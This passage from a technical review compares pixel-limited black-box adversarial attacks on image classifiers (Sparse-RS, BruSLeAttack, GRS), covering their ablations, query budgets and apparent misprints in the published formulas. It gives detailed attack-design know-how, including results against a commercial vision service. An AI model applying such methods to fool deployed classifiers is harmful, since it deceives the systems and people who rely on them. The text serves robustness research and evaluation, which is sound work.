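One reason for the small differences is that the schedule shrinks every starting fraction by the same factor. With k = 50, even a starting fraction of 1 means replacing 25 pixels at first and two at the end. Starting fractions of 0.01 and 0.05 both round to swapping one pixel at a time throughout. An attack that swapped only single pixels therefore succeeded about as often on VGG-16 as one that began with larger swaps.

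The second test kept the share of swapped pixels constant instead of shrinking it. Each version of the attack swapped either a single pixel, 5%, 15%, 30%, 50% or all of its pixels throughout. Small swaps reached a high success rate but took more queries, especially at the median and with larger k. The largest swaps succeeded clearly less often. This matches the model, in which large swaps find the first helpful pixels quickly and then stall.

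At one extreme, random search replaces all k pixels with new ones in every query. Greedy acceptance still records the best set so far, but the next proposal uses none of its pixels, so the attack never builds on what it has found.

Croce and colleagues concluded that the attack needs an initial exploration phase with large steps and a more local search later. Their test doesn't quite isolate the effect of exploration, because a larger swap in Sparse-RS both brings in more new pixels per query and throws out more old ones. A better test would hold the swap size q fixed and vary how many of the incoming pixels haven't been tried before. Sparse-RS can't do this because it doesn't record which pixels it has tried.

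The starting fraction that works best on VGG-16 may also not be best for other networks. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was stronger on CIFAR-10 with tuned settings than with its original ones. The current evaluation script starts at 0.8 on adversarially trained networks and keeps 0.3 on ordinary ones. On the adversarially trained networks, it also replaces the margin with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues started lower, at 0.1. With k = 150 and 100,000 queries, those attacks succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG-16 and 95.6% for ResNet-50.

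### Ten runs with different random choices

Because random search depends on chance, it might succeed in one run and fail in the next. Croce and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack on both ImageNet networks with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random draws. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs. Each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

| Network | k | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
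|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 97.4 ± 0.42% | 745 ± 43 | 86 ± 5 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 99.8 ± 0.14% | 335 ± 17 | 43 ± 3 |
| VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 193 ± 16 | 26 ± 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6 ± 0.70% | 1,187 ± 48 | 166 ± 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 99.7 ± 0.15% | 571 ± 26 | 74 ± 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 365 ± 19 | 49 ± 3 |

The success rate hardly depends on the seed, but a difference of half a percentage point between two attacks at k = 50 could still be due to chance.

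The averages are seven to nine times the medians because attacks on a few hard images use most of the queries. On ResNet-50 with k = 50, failed attacks account for about 540 of the average of 1,187 queries. Successful attacks averaged 686 queries, with a median of 135.

The larger early swaps fool most images, and the thousands of single-pixel swaps that follow are for the minority that remain. With k = 150, the attack fools half the images within the first 50 queries, while it is still replacing 22 pixels at a time. With k = 50, it fools the typical image while swapping three at a time. This explains why small constant swaps hurt the median query count more than the success rate, because they slow the attack on easy images, while hard images get single swaps in either case.

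### Moving a patch or repainting it

Croce and colleagues ran a related attack in which the split between new and kept pixels is an explicit setting. Instead of scattered pixels, the attack changes one solid square of 20 by 20 pixels, called an adversarial patch. Each query either moves the patch to another position, which covers new pixels, or repaints part of it where it is. They varied the ratio of moves to repaints, with 10,000 queries per image and five seeds:

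| Moves : repaints | VGG-16, success rate | VGG-16, median queries | ResNet-50, success rate | ResNet-50, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 76.8% | 779 | 72.0% | 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 82.4% | 485 | 75.3% | 443 |
| 1 : 1 | 86.8% | 352 | 79.6% | 316 |
| 1 : 4 | 87.8% | 429 | 79.5% | 438 |
| 1 : 9 | 87.5% | 542 | 78.4% | 533 |

Using too many moves lowered the success rate by up to 11 percentage points, while using too few lowered it by about one point at most but made the typical attack slower. An equal split gave the lowest median query count on both networks, and the success rate was nearly the same when moves made up anywhere from a tenth to half of the queries. Swap sizes showed a similar pattern, in which too much change led to more failures and too little mostly slowed the attack.

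The best ratio for patches doesn't apply directly to scattered pixels, because a patch keeps its colours when it moves, so a move tests a new position without losing the pattern the attack has built. The moves also shrink over the run, from up to three quarters of the image's width at the start to nothing at the end.

### Starting again

A known weakness of greedy acceptance is that an attack that makes only single swaps gets stuck when no single swap lowers the margin, even if some pair of swaps would. It then stays stuck until its queries run out. Restarting from a new random set of pixels may help, but it discards the attack's current changed set.

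Croce and colleagues used restarts on two MNIST (handwritten-digit) classifiers built to resist attacks. With k = 12 and five starts of 10,000 queries each, Sparse-RS reached robust errors of 55% and 51%. CornerSearch reached 29% and 28% with 50,000 queries. They didn't run Sparse-RS with a single long start, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restarts contributed.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* provides better evidence, using a gradient-guided search with the same greedy acceptance. In 13 tests on CIFAR-10, it compared two separate runs of 10,000 steps each with one run of 23,000. The two short runs together broke more images in nine of the tests. The gains were at most 1.4 percentage points, and the long run did better on both networks that had trained on sparse attacks. At least after the first 10,000 steps, a second start therefore seems to help slightly more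 than extending the first run in most cases. The paper does not test whether this holds for a blind search.

### Random search in the 2026 tests

The ablations and seed counts are historical results from a 2022 paper that tested two ImageNet networks without adversarial training, but the attack itself, Sparse-RS, has remained in use. Zhong and Liu made it the only black-box attack in sparse-AutoAttack, a set of three attacks for measuring how well a network resists changes to a few pixels. The set first runs two versions of their white-box attack, Sparse-PGD, and then runs Sparse-RS on the images that are still unbroken. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* still described this set as the evaluation standard.

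Sparse-RS left the lowest robust accuracy of the three attacks in eight of that work's 13 CIFAR-10 tests, even though the other two can read the network's gradients. The difference was largest on two networks trained on examples from Sparse-PGD, where the better white-box run left robust accuracies of 75.0% and 80.5%, and Sparse-RS left 35.2% and 61.4%. All three attacks together did almost no better than Sparse-RS alone. The gradients of those two networks ranked new pixels worse than chance, which misleads an attack that follows them but does not affect one that picks pixels at random.

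On ImageNet, Sparse-RS was the strongest member on four of five networks at a pixel limit of k = 20, on two at k = 50 and on none at k = 100. The largest difference was on XCiT-S12, a transformer, where Sparse-RS at k = 100 left 34.0% of the images correctly classified, compared with 15.8% for the better white-box run. Random draws probably become a handicap as the number of changed pixels grows, because a budget of 10,000 queries allows 500 per pixel at k = 20 but only 100 at k = 100.

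## Does a record of which pixels mattered help?

Sparse-RS keeps no record of the pixels it rejects, and it is as likely to drop a pixel it has kept through many swaps as one it has just added. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) adds a record to this kind of search by counting what has happened to each pixel. It uses the counts to choose which pixels to drop and which to try next.

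BruSLeAttack accepts changes greedily, as Sparse-RS does, but apart from the record it differs in three ways: it gives each pixel a fixed colour, favours pixels whose colour would change a lot, and follows a different schedule for the size of its swaps. Any of these could raise the success rate, so it is hard to tell how much the record itself contributes.

### A fixed colour for every pixel

Before its first query, the attack generates a random image the size of the target image, in which each pixel has one of the eight extreme colours. This synthetic image stays the same for the whole attack. To alter a pixel, the attack copies the colour at the same position in the synthetic image, so it only has to choose which pixels to alter. It stores this choice as a binary mask, a grid with a 1 for every altered pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. The mask always contains k ones. The attack tries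 ten random masks and starts its search from the one with the lowest loss.

Vo and colleagues describe the resulting search space as eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS, which is right for a single pixel change. For a full set of k changed pixels, the space is 8ᵏ times smaller, or about 10¹⁸ times at k = 20. The drawback is that a well-placed pixel with a poor colour can never get a better one.

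Fixed colours also make a record easier to interpret. If the colour changed with every draw, the record would count a failure against a position even though only one of the eight possible colours had failed there.

### Two counts and a weight

The attack keeps two counts for each pixel. The count n goes up by one at every query for which the pixel is in the current changed set, in the proposed one, or in both. The count a goes up by one when the attack proposes to drop the pixel and then rejects the proposal. Together they give the pixel a weight:

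weight = (a + z) / (n + z), with z = 0.01

To build a proposal, the attack first draws which of the changed pixels to keep, then draws new pixels to change from the rest of the image. Both draws favor pixels with higher weights, so a high weight makes a changed pixel more likely to be kept and an unchanged pixel more likely to be tried.

Suppose pixels C and D are in the first changed set, so n starts at 1 for both. The attack's first swap keeps D and replaces C with B. The loss rises, so the attack rejects the swap. The attack has not yet tried changing pixel A.

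| Pixel | What has happened to it | a | n | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never altered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Tried once, in a rejected swap | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| C | In the set; dropping it failed | 1 | 2 | 0.5025 |
| D | In the set; no swap has dropped it | 0 | 2 | 0.0050 |

If C and D were the only changed pixels and the attack could keep just one, it would now keep C 99% of the time, while Sparse-RS would keep C half the time. Among the unchanged pixels, the attack is 101 times as likely to choose A next as B. The record therefore makes the attack exploit more when choosing which pixels to keep and explore more when choosing which to add.

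Once the attack has tried every pixel, it turns to those it has tried least, because a second failure roughly halves a pixel's weight again. Pixels that were once in the changed set rank between unseen pixels and those that failed. For example, a pixel with n = 20 that survived four attempts to drop it before a better pixel replaced it has a weight of 0.20. The attack is about 20 times as likely to bring it back as to retry B, but five times as likely to try an unseen pixel instead.

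The strong preference for unseen pixels follows from the published formulas, although Vo and colleagues present the record as a way to learn which pixels have influence. They add the constant z only to avoid dividing zero by zero, but it also sets the strength of this preference. With z = 0.1, A would be 11 times as likely as B, rather than 101 times. They don't vary z in their ablations.

The weights come from a Bayesian argument. Vo and colleagues treat the chance of drawing each pixel as unknown and describe it with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It has one parameter per pixel, which starts at 1 so that no pixel has an advantage. After each query, the attack sets the parameter to

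1 + [(a + z) / (n + z) − 1]

which simplifies to the weight above. In an ordinary Dirichlet update, each observation adds to a parameter, so evidence accumulates. Here a parameter can never rise above its starting value, and only unseen pixels keep that value. The attack then uses just the average of the distribution, in which each pixel's probability is its parameter divided by the sum of them all. In practice this amounts to a weighted lottery.

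Equation 9, as printed, contradicts this account. It adds to a when a rejected swap would have brought the pixel into the set, instead of when the swap would have dropped it. Pixel B would then have a weight of 1, the same as an unseen pixel, and C would not be protected. However, the definition before the equation and the pseudocode in Algorithm 4 both add to a for the dropped pixel. Vo and colleagues give the same reasoning in their conference slides, where they say that if replacing a pixel tends to raise the loss, the attack should replace it less often. The equation is almost certainly a misprint that exchanges the old and new masks. The same equation appears in the first author's earlier thesis, Vo (2023), *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*.

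### What a rejected swap reveals

The record stores only whether the loss fell, not by how much it changed or which pixels in the swap were responsible. If the attack replaces 20 pixels and the loss rises even slightly, all 20 dropped pixels gain credit. Any unseen pixels among the 20 new ones lose 99% of their weight, even if one of them would have helped the attack.

Single swaps have this problem too. In the simplified model with 20 changed pixels, an attack that already has nine helpful pixels drops one of them in 45% of its swaps. If the new pixel in such a swap is also helpful, the two effects cancel out and the loss doesn't fall. The attack then rejects the swap and gives the new pixel the same low weight as a useless one.

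Inside the changed set, the counts measure a pixel's influence less well than they are meant to. A pixel still in the set has survived every attempt to drop it since it joined, so its weight is roughly the share of queries in which the attack tried to drop it. Useless pixels also survive most attempts, because the replacement is usually no better. In the model, at least 95% of the single swaps that drop a useless pixel fail. If a strong pixel and a useless one have each survived one attempt in ten queries, both have a weight of about 0.10.

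A pixel joins the set because its swap lowered the loss, but it starts with a weight of about 0.01, so the attack is likely to try dropping it soon. If that attempt fails, the weight jumps and the pixel is unlikely to be dropped for a while. Weak pixels tend to leave the set sooner than strong ones, but greedy acceptance is enough to cause that, and Sparse-RS also uses greedy acceptance.

The model also gives a rough upper limit on how many queries a record could save. In the earlier example, where ten of the 20 pixels must be helpful, blind single swaps take about 300 queries. An attack that used a perfect record of which of its pixels were helpful, and so never dropped one, would need about 220. If it also never tried a useless pixel twice, it would need just under 200. When all 20 pixels must be helpful, never dropping a helpful pixel would reduce the average from about 2,070 queries to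 about 510, and also avoiding repeats would reduce it to about 390. A good record should therefore save the most queries when the pixel limit is tight.

### Choosing pixels that change more

When the attack draws new pixels, it multiplies each pixel's weight by the average difference, across red, green and blue, between the pixel's original colour and its colour in the synthetic image. These differences don't depend on any query, and Vo and colleagues call the grid of them a dissimilarity map. A black pixel that would turn white scores 1. One that would stay black scores 0, so the attack never uses a query on it. A mid-grey pixel scores 0.5 whatever its new colour.

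Vo and colleagues reason that a larger change in colour moves the image further towards the decision boundary, which matters most when the attack can change only a few pixels. The map usually affects the choice of pixel less than the record does. An unseen pixel with a score of 0.1 is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a pixel with a perfect score that failed once.

### A changing rate that grows in print

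The attack also has to decide how many pixels to replace at each query. Vo calls for balancing exploration and exploitation by replacing many pixels at first and few near the end. Here, the two terms refer to the number of pixels replaced, while the record determines which ones.

The published formula for the share of the changed set to replace at query t is

λ(t) = λ₀ (t^m₁ + m₂^t), with m₁ = 0.24 and m₂ = 0.997

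The second term shrinks, but the first grows faster, so the share rises. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, where λ₀ is 0.05, it would rise from 10% at the first query to 46% at query 10,000. For untargeted attacks, where λ₀ is 0.3, it would pass 100% at about query 42, and the attack would have to replace more pixels than it has. The attack therefore can't be using this formula, although the thesis and the paper both print it.

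A minus sign in front of m₁ would fix the problem and match Vo and colleagues' name for the constant, the "power decay parameter". The share would then fall from 10% to about 0.5% over 10,000 queries. With k = 300, the attack would replace 29 pixels in its first swap and one at the end. Other corrections would also make the share shrink, so the exact schedule remains uncertain.

### Faster than Sparse-RS, but often not by much in the end

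Vo and colleagues compared the attacks on 500 pairs from ImageNet, each an image and a target class. They also ran BruSLeAttack without its dissimilarity map. An attack limited to 0.2%, 0.4% or 0.6% of the pixels can change about 100, 200 or 300 of them.

| Pixels changed | Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Sparse-RS | 9.4% | 20.6% | 29.6% | 33.4% | 38.4% |
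| 0.2% | BruSLeAttack, no map | 8.8% | 19.6% | 27.4% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| 0.2% | BruSLeAttack | 12.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 36.6% | 40.4% |
| 0.4% | Sparse-RS | 23.6% | 48.4% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| 0.4% | BruSLeAttack, no map | 30.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| 0.4% | BruSLeAttack | 33.2% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6% | Sparse-RS | 29.6% | 57.6% | 73.2% | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| 0.6% | BruSLeAttack, no map | 43.6% | 71.6% | 85.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% |
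| 0.6% | BruSLeAttack | 45.4% | 75.6% | 87.4% | 91.8% | 94.6% |

With 100 pixels, a record of which pixels mattered does not help on its own. After 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack without the map and Sparse-RS differ by one pair, and the full attack's lead of two to three points depends on the map. Sparse-RS could use a similar map, since comparing two colours takes no queries.

With 300 pixels, BruSLeAttack without the map leads Sparse-RS by 14 points after 2,000 queries but by only 2.6 points after 10,000. The benefit is mostly speed, since it succeeds about as often after 4,000 queries as Sparse-RS does after 6,000. It therefore mainly helps attackers with a small query limit.

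Larger tests on other networks and image collections show a lead almost everywhere, but its size varies. In the table, SIN stands for Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures. ViT is a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image from its first layers. STL-10 contains 96 by 96 pixel images in ten classes.

| Test | k | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
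| ResNet-50, targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50 (SIN), targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 59.2% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 (SIN), targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| ViT, targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| ViT, targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| STL-10, targeted | 50 | 1,000 | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| STL-10, targeted | 50 | 4,000 | 91.6% | 94.1% |
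| CIFAR-10, targeted | 20 | 100 | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 20 | 500 | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 100 | 1,000 | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| ViT, untargeted | 100 | 1,000 | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| ViT, untargeted | 100 | 5,000 | 92.2% | 92.6% |

The STL-10 result is the most reliable because it covers about 60,000 pairs. BruSLeAttack's lead shrinks as the number of queries grows in nearly every test, partly because success rates near 100% leave little room for a lead. In the harder targeted attack on ViT, it is still 12.5 points ahead after 10,000 queries.

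Vo and colleagues also tested both attacks on Google's image-recognition service, using ten images and limiting each attack to 250 changed pixels and 5,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack succeeded on all ten. They write that Sparse-RS failed on four, though their lists of query counts show five failures. On a picture of a flower, BruSLeAttack needed 99 queries and Sparse-RS needed 211. On a picture of a car, BruSLeAttack needed about 1,800 and Sparse-RS needed 4,660. Ten images are too few to measure the difference precisely.

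These tests may understate how well Sparse-RS can perform. In the untargeted test on ResNet-50 with k = 100, it succeeded on 95.4% of images within 5,000 queries. Croce and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported 99.7% with 10,000 queries on the same type of network and at the same k. The extra queries probably don't explain the whole gap, because the success rate in the newer test rose by only one percentage point between 3,000 and 5,000 queries. The two groups also used different images and perhaps different settings. The 4.3-point gap between the two Sparse-RS results is larger than BruSLeAttack's 3.2-point lead.

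Later researchers have nevertheless treated BruSLeAttack as the stronger attack. In 2025, Wang and colleagues chose it as the pixel-limited attack to compare with GreedyPixel. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, still called it the state of the art among score-based attacks with a pixel limit.

### Where the early lead comes from

Using a record to avoid tested pixels can't explain much of the early lead on ImageNet, because few draws would be repeats anyway. With k = 300 and the starting fraction that Croce and colleagues used for targeted attacks, Sparse-RS draws a pixel about 9,000 times in its first 2,000 queries. Fewer than one in ten of these draws repeats an earlier one, because the photograph has so many pixels.

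Better protection of helpful pixels could save more, but it doesn't explain the pattern of results well. The simplified model predicts the largest savings under a tight pixel limit, when most of the changed pixels have to be helpful. In the tests without the map, the record brought no gain at the tightest limit and the largest gain at the loosest. The model may be too crude here, because real pixels differ in strength.

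Swap size is another possible cause. Sparse-RS shrinks its swaps on a schedule that stretches with the query limit, so a run planned for 10,000 queries makes larger swaps at query 1,500 than one planned for 2,000. If Vo and colleagues took the early results from runs planned for 10,000 queries, they compared BruSLeAttack with a version of Sparse-RS that was not set up to finish early.

### Memory or fewer colours?

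The fixed colour image is a further candidate, and here there is a direct test. After the conference's reviewers raised the point, Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS a synthetic colour image of its own, so that it too had only one colour per pixel. They ran it on ResNet-50 with 1,000 image-target pairs:

| Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS, fixed colours | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
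| 0.4% | 4,000 | 49.9% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.4% | 10,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| 0.6% | 4,000 | 59.6% | 58.7% | 75.1% |
| 0.6% | 10,000 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| 1.0% | 4,000 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| 1.0% | 10,000 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Fixing the colours didn't improve Sparse-RS and sometimes made it a point or two worse. So the smaller colour space alone doesn't explain BruSLeAttack's lead. Vo and colleagues conclude that the attack also needs to learn from its past swaps.

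The test only partly supports that conclusion, because the two attacks in the last columns differ in more than the record. BruSLeAttack also has a dissimilarity map, a changing rate and a choice among ten starting masks. The earlier comparison shows that the map adds little at 0.6%, but no ablation removes only the record.

An easy way to run such an ablation is to raise the starting values of the Dirichlet parameters. If they started at 100 instead of 1, an unseen pixel would have a weight of 100 and one that had failed once would have a weight of about 99, so the attack would draw pixels almost uniformly. Vo and colleagues expect higher starting values to slow the attack's learning, but they give no success rates for them.

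There is also evidence that the record and the fixed colours depend on each other. On CIFAR-10, with 500 queries per targeted attack, Vo and colleagues let BruSLeAttack choose among two or four random colours for each pixel:

| k | One colour | Two colours | Four colours | Sparse-RS, eight colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.2% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 90.2% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 89.2% |
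| 30 | 96.6% | 85.9% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 91.2% | 95.3% | 98.0% |

When BruSLeAttack could choose between colours, it did worse than Sparse-RS, which has more colours and keeps no record. A likely reason is that the record needs separate data for each combination of position and colour, and 500 queries are too few to collect it. This can't fully explain the result, because four colours did better than two at the higher pixel limits.

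Adding fixed colours to Sparse-RS brought no gain, perhaps because Sparse-RS keeps no record of which pixels failed and so cannot benefit from colours that stay the same. In BruSLeAttack, fixed colours mean that a pixel that failed once would have the same colour on a second try, although the pixels around it may have changed.

The choice of colours also matters. When Vo and colleagues filled the synthetic image with colours from the whole range instead of the eight extremes, the success rate at k = 10 fell from 68.2% to 55.5%. With colours clustered around mid-grey, it fell to 41.5%. They also tried making the synthetic image differ more from the photograph by favouring colours common in the photograph's negative. This raised the success rate to 70.2% at k = 10 but lowered it slightly at k = 30 and k = 40. As with the dissimilarity map, a bigger change per pixel helps most when the attack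 can change only a few pixels.

### Small differences between settings

BruSLeAttack's success rate depends only slightly on how fast its swaps shrink. On ImageNet, Vo and colleagues found that starting values of 0.03 and 0.05 for the changing rate λ₀ gave results within 2.8 percentage points of each other at every pixel and query limit. The smaller value usually did worse, which they attribute to the extra queries it needs to make enough changes. Values of 0.07 and 0.1 made the attack slower to reach its best success rate.

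On CIFAR-10, two standard schedules came within 1.1 points of the original: step decay, which cuts the rate at intervals, and cosine annealing, which lowers it along a smooth curve. Changing λ₀, m₁ or m₂ lowered the success rate by at most 2.3 points. Some of these differences are due to chance. Ten runs at k = 20 with different random seeds, and so different synthetic images, gave success rates from 90.2% to 91.4%.

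These differences are small, but BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10 is also small. At k = 20 and 500 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 90.2% of pairs and Sparse-RS on 89.2%. With five of the eight alternative settings and schedules that Vo and colleagues tried, BruSLeAttack's success rate fell below that of Sparse-RS. They also appear to have chosen BruSLeAttack's settings on the same images they used for the comparison, which tends to inflate its success rate.

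## When does returning to the same pixels waste queries?

An attack that draws pixels without regard to its past queries will sometimes draw one it has already tried. BruSLeAttack mostly avoids this by giving a pixel that has failed once about a hundredth of the weight of an untried pixel. How many queries such a rule can save depends on how often the attack would otherwise repeat pixels and how likely a second try is to succeed.

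The number of repeats is simple to calculate. If an attack draws n pixels at random from an image of N pixels, the average number of different pixels among them is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

The table applies this to 10,000 draws, one for each query in a full run of single swaps. In the last row, a draw counts as a repeat only if an earlier draw gave the same pixel the same one of the eight extreme colours.

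| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Different pixels drawn | 1,024 | about 9,070 |
| Average draws per pixel | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Draws that repeat a pixel | 90% | 9% |
| Draws that repeat a pixel and its colour | 42% | 1% |

On an ImageNet photograph, banning repeats would save at most about 930 of the 10,000 queries, and most attacks end long before reaching that limit. Half of the Sparse-RS attacks on ResNet-50 with k = 50 succeed within about 700 draws, of which about five are repeats. On a CIFAR-10 image, repeats make up more than a third of the first 1,024 draws.

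### How much one failure proves

Returning to a pixel can still be useful. The attack may find a better colour for it, or drop a weaker pixel to make room for it. The other changed pixels may also be different from those at the first try, so the same change may have a different effect.

In the earlier additive model (1,024 pixels, k = 20, 50 helpful pixels), suppose the attack tries an outside pixel in a single swap and rejects the result. The table gives the chance that this pixel is helpful anyway.

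| Helpful pixels held | Before any try | After one failure, if every colour works | After one failure, if two of eight colours work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 9 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 19 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |

If the attack holds no helpful pixels and every colour works, a failed swap proves that the new pixel is useless. Once the attack holds nine helpful pixels, 45% of its swaps drop one of them and fail regardless of which pixel they bring in, so retrying a pixel is still worth almost half as much as querying an unseen one. If the attack holds nine helpful pixels and only two of the eight colours work, a retry is worth more than four fifths as much.

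An attack should still prefer unseen pixels while any remain, because trying a new pixel uses one query, the same as returning to an old one. But this preference saves little on ImageNet, where repeats are rare, and little per repeat when colours are random. It matters more on CIFAR-10, where failures accumulate. If the attack already holds nine helpful pixels and two of the eight colours work, ten failures reduce the chance that a pixel is helpful from 4.1% to 1.0%.

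Rules against returning to the same pixel are almost as old as black-box attacks on images. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes a search that changes five pixels per round and doesn't change them again for the next 30 rounds. The rule excludes pixels that have just proved useful, to stop the attack from repeatedly changing the most sensitive ones.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which never draws the same direction twice. In its pixel version, a direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack raises that value by a fixed step and, if that doesn't help, lowers it instead. Because directions never repeat, no two steps can cancel each other or add up on the same value. This can't save many queries on a photograph with 150,528 colour values, because even if repeats were allowed, they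 would make up only about 3% of 10,000 random draws.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

Repeats become a bigger problem when an attack keeps returning to the pixels at the top of a ranking. The best evidence comes from Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), a white-box attack introduced in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Apart from its use of the gradient, GRS works much like Sparse-RS, accepting changes greedily and shrinking its swaps on a similar schedule.

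GRS uses the gradient to rank the pixels it could swap in and those it could swap out. For each pixel outside the changed set, it predicts how far the margin would fall if each of the pixel's colour values moved to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the margin more. For example, if a colour value is 0.2 and the gradient there is −0.5, raising the value to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The pixel's score is the sum of the largest predicted drops for red, green and blue. For each pixel already in the set, GRS estimates how much of the current drop in margin is due to that pixel, and it gives priority to removing those that contribute least.

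The attack then draws pixels at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(z / T)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. The temperature T sets how closely the attack follows the ranking. At T = 4, a pixel three standard deviations above the average is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average pixel, and at T = 1 it is 20 times as likely. For a pixel ten standard deviations above, the ratios are 12 and 22,000. A very high temperature makes the draws almost uniform, as in Sparse-RS. GRS uses T = 4 for the pixels it adds and T = 1 for the pixels it drops.

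The last rule in GRS is a tabu list, a general optimisation technique that bars recent moves. Once GRS has proposed adding or dropping a pixel, it doesn't propose that pixel again until it accepts a swap, because the gradient, and therefore both rankings, stays the same until the image changes. GRS clears the list early if it runs short of eligible pixels to add or to drop.

In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS did at least as well as the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack and was at most one percentage point worse than the full set of attacks. On the five ImageNet networks at k = 50, it broke 1.8 to 13.9 percentage points more images than Sparse-RS. But each GRS step also needs a gradient, so it takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query.

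### Following the ranking too closely

The researchers chose these settings by comparing several versions of the attack on 500 ImageNet images, with k = 50 and 10,000 steps. They used two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, called Salman and Wong here after the lead researchers who trained them. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. "Loosely" means T = 4 and "closely" means T = 1. Every version in the table sets the colours of new pixels from the gradient.

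| Choice of pixels to add | Choice of pixels to drop | Tabu list | Salman | Wong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Blind | No | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Blind | Follows ranking closely | No | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Blind | Follows ranking closely | Yes | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Follows ranking loosely | Follows ranking closely | No | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Follows ranking loosely | Follows ranking closely | Yes | 7.4% | 7.8% |
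| Follows ranking closely | Follows ranking closely | Yes | 13.0% | 11.0% |

The worst version followed the ranking closely when adding pixels. It failed on 13.0% and 11.0% of the images, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% for the version that followed the ranking loosely. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient, failed on 11.0% and 10.8%, so following the ranking closely eliminated the attack's advantage from using the gradient.

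The ranking is misleading at the top on these networks. The researchers checked the highest-ranked 0.1% of outside pixels, about 50 per photograph, on the Wong network. On average, the gradient predicted that adding one of these pixels would lower the margin by 0.079, but adding one raised it by 0.053. A ResNet-18 trained by Salman's group gave a similar result, with a predicted fall of 0.074 and an actual rise of 0.020. On these networks, the pixels with the steepest gradients are also those where the effect of a large change differs most from the prediction.

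On CIFAR-10, predictions at the top of the ranking were too optimistic, but the ranking was still useful. On one adversarially trained network, the top 0.1% was predicted to lower the margin by 0.461 but lowered it by only 0.072, while adding a pixel from the rest of the image raised it slightly.

Scores on the adversarially trained ImageNet networks also contain extreme outliers, which makes the temperature matter more. Even at T = 4, the top 1% of pixels received 18% to 24% of the proposals on three of these networks, compared with 3% to 5% on CIFAR-10. At T = 2, the attack effectively chose among about two pixels out of 50,126.

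Measuring one step at a time can overstate how well an attack does by following the ranking closely. On the Wong network, researchers estimated that an attack following both rankings closely would have 20.6% of its single swaps accepted, compared with 13.7% for blind swaps. Over a full run, such an attack did worse than the blind one, probably because the one-step estimate doesn't include what happens after a failure, when the attack returns to the same few pixels.

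### What the tabu list adds

With k = 50 and single swaps, GRS's list never bars more than 50 pixels outside the set at once, or a thousandth of the photograph. Each failure bars one pixel inside the set and one outside it. After 50 failures in a row, no pixel in the set is left to drop, so GRS clears the whole list.

This may explain why the version that followed the add ranking closely did poorly even with a tabu list. 50 is also roughly the number of pixels in the misleading top 0.1%, so the attack could work through those pixels, clear its list and start on them again.

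When the ranking was followed loosely, ranked additions did better than blind additions only with the list. On the two ResNet-50 networks, they left 1.4 and 0.2 points fewer images unbroken than blind additions with the list, but 1.2 and 1.0 points more without it.

The researchers then removed only the tabu list from the finished attack and ran it on images they hadn't used to choose its settings. The second column of the table gives the share of proposed additions that would fall on the top 1% of outside pixels at T = 4 without the list.

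| Network | Share on top 1% | With list | Without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (Salman) | 24.0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Wong) | 21.5% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Salman) | 18.5% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
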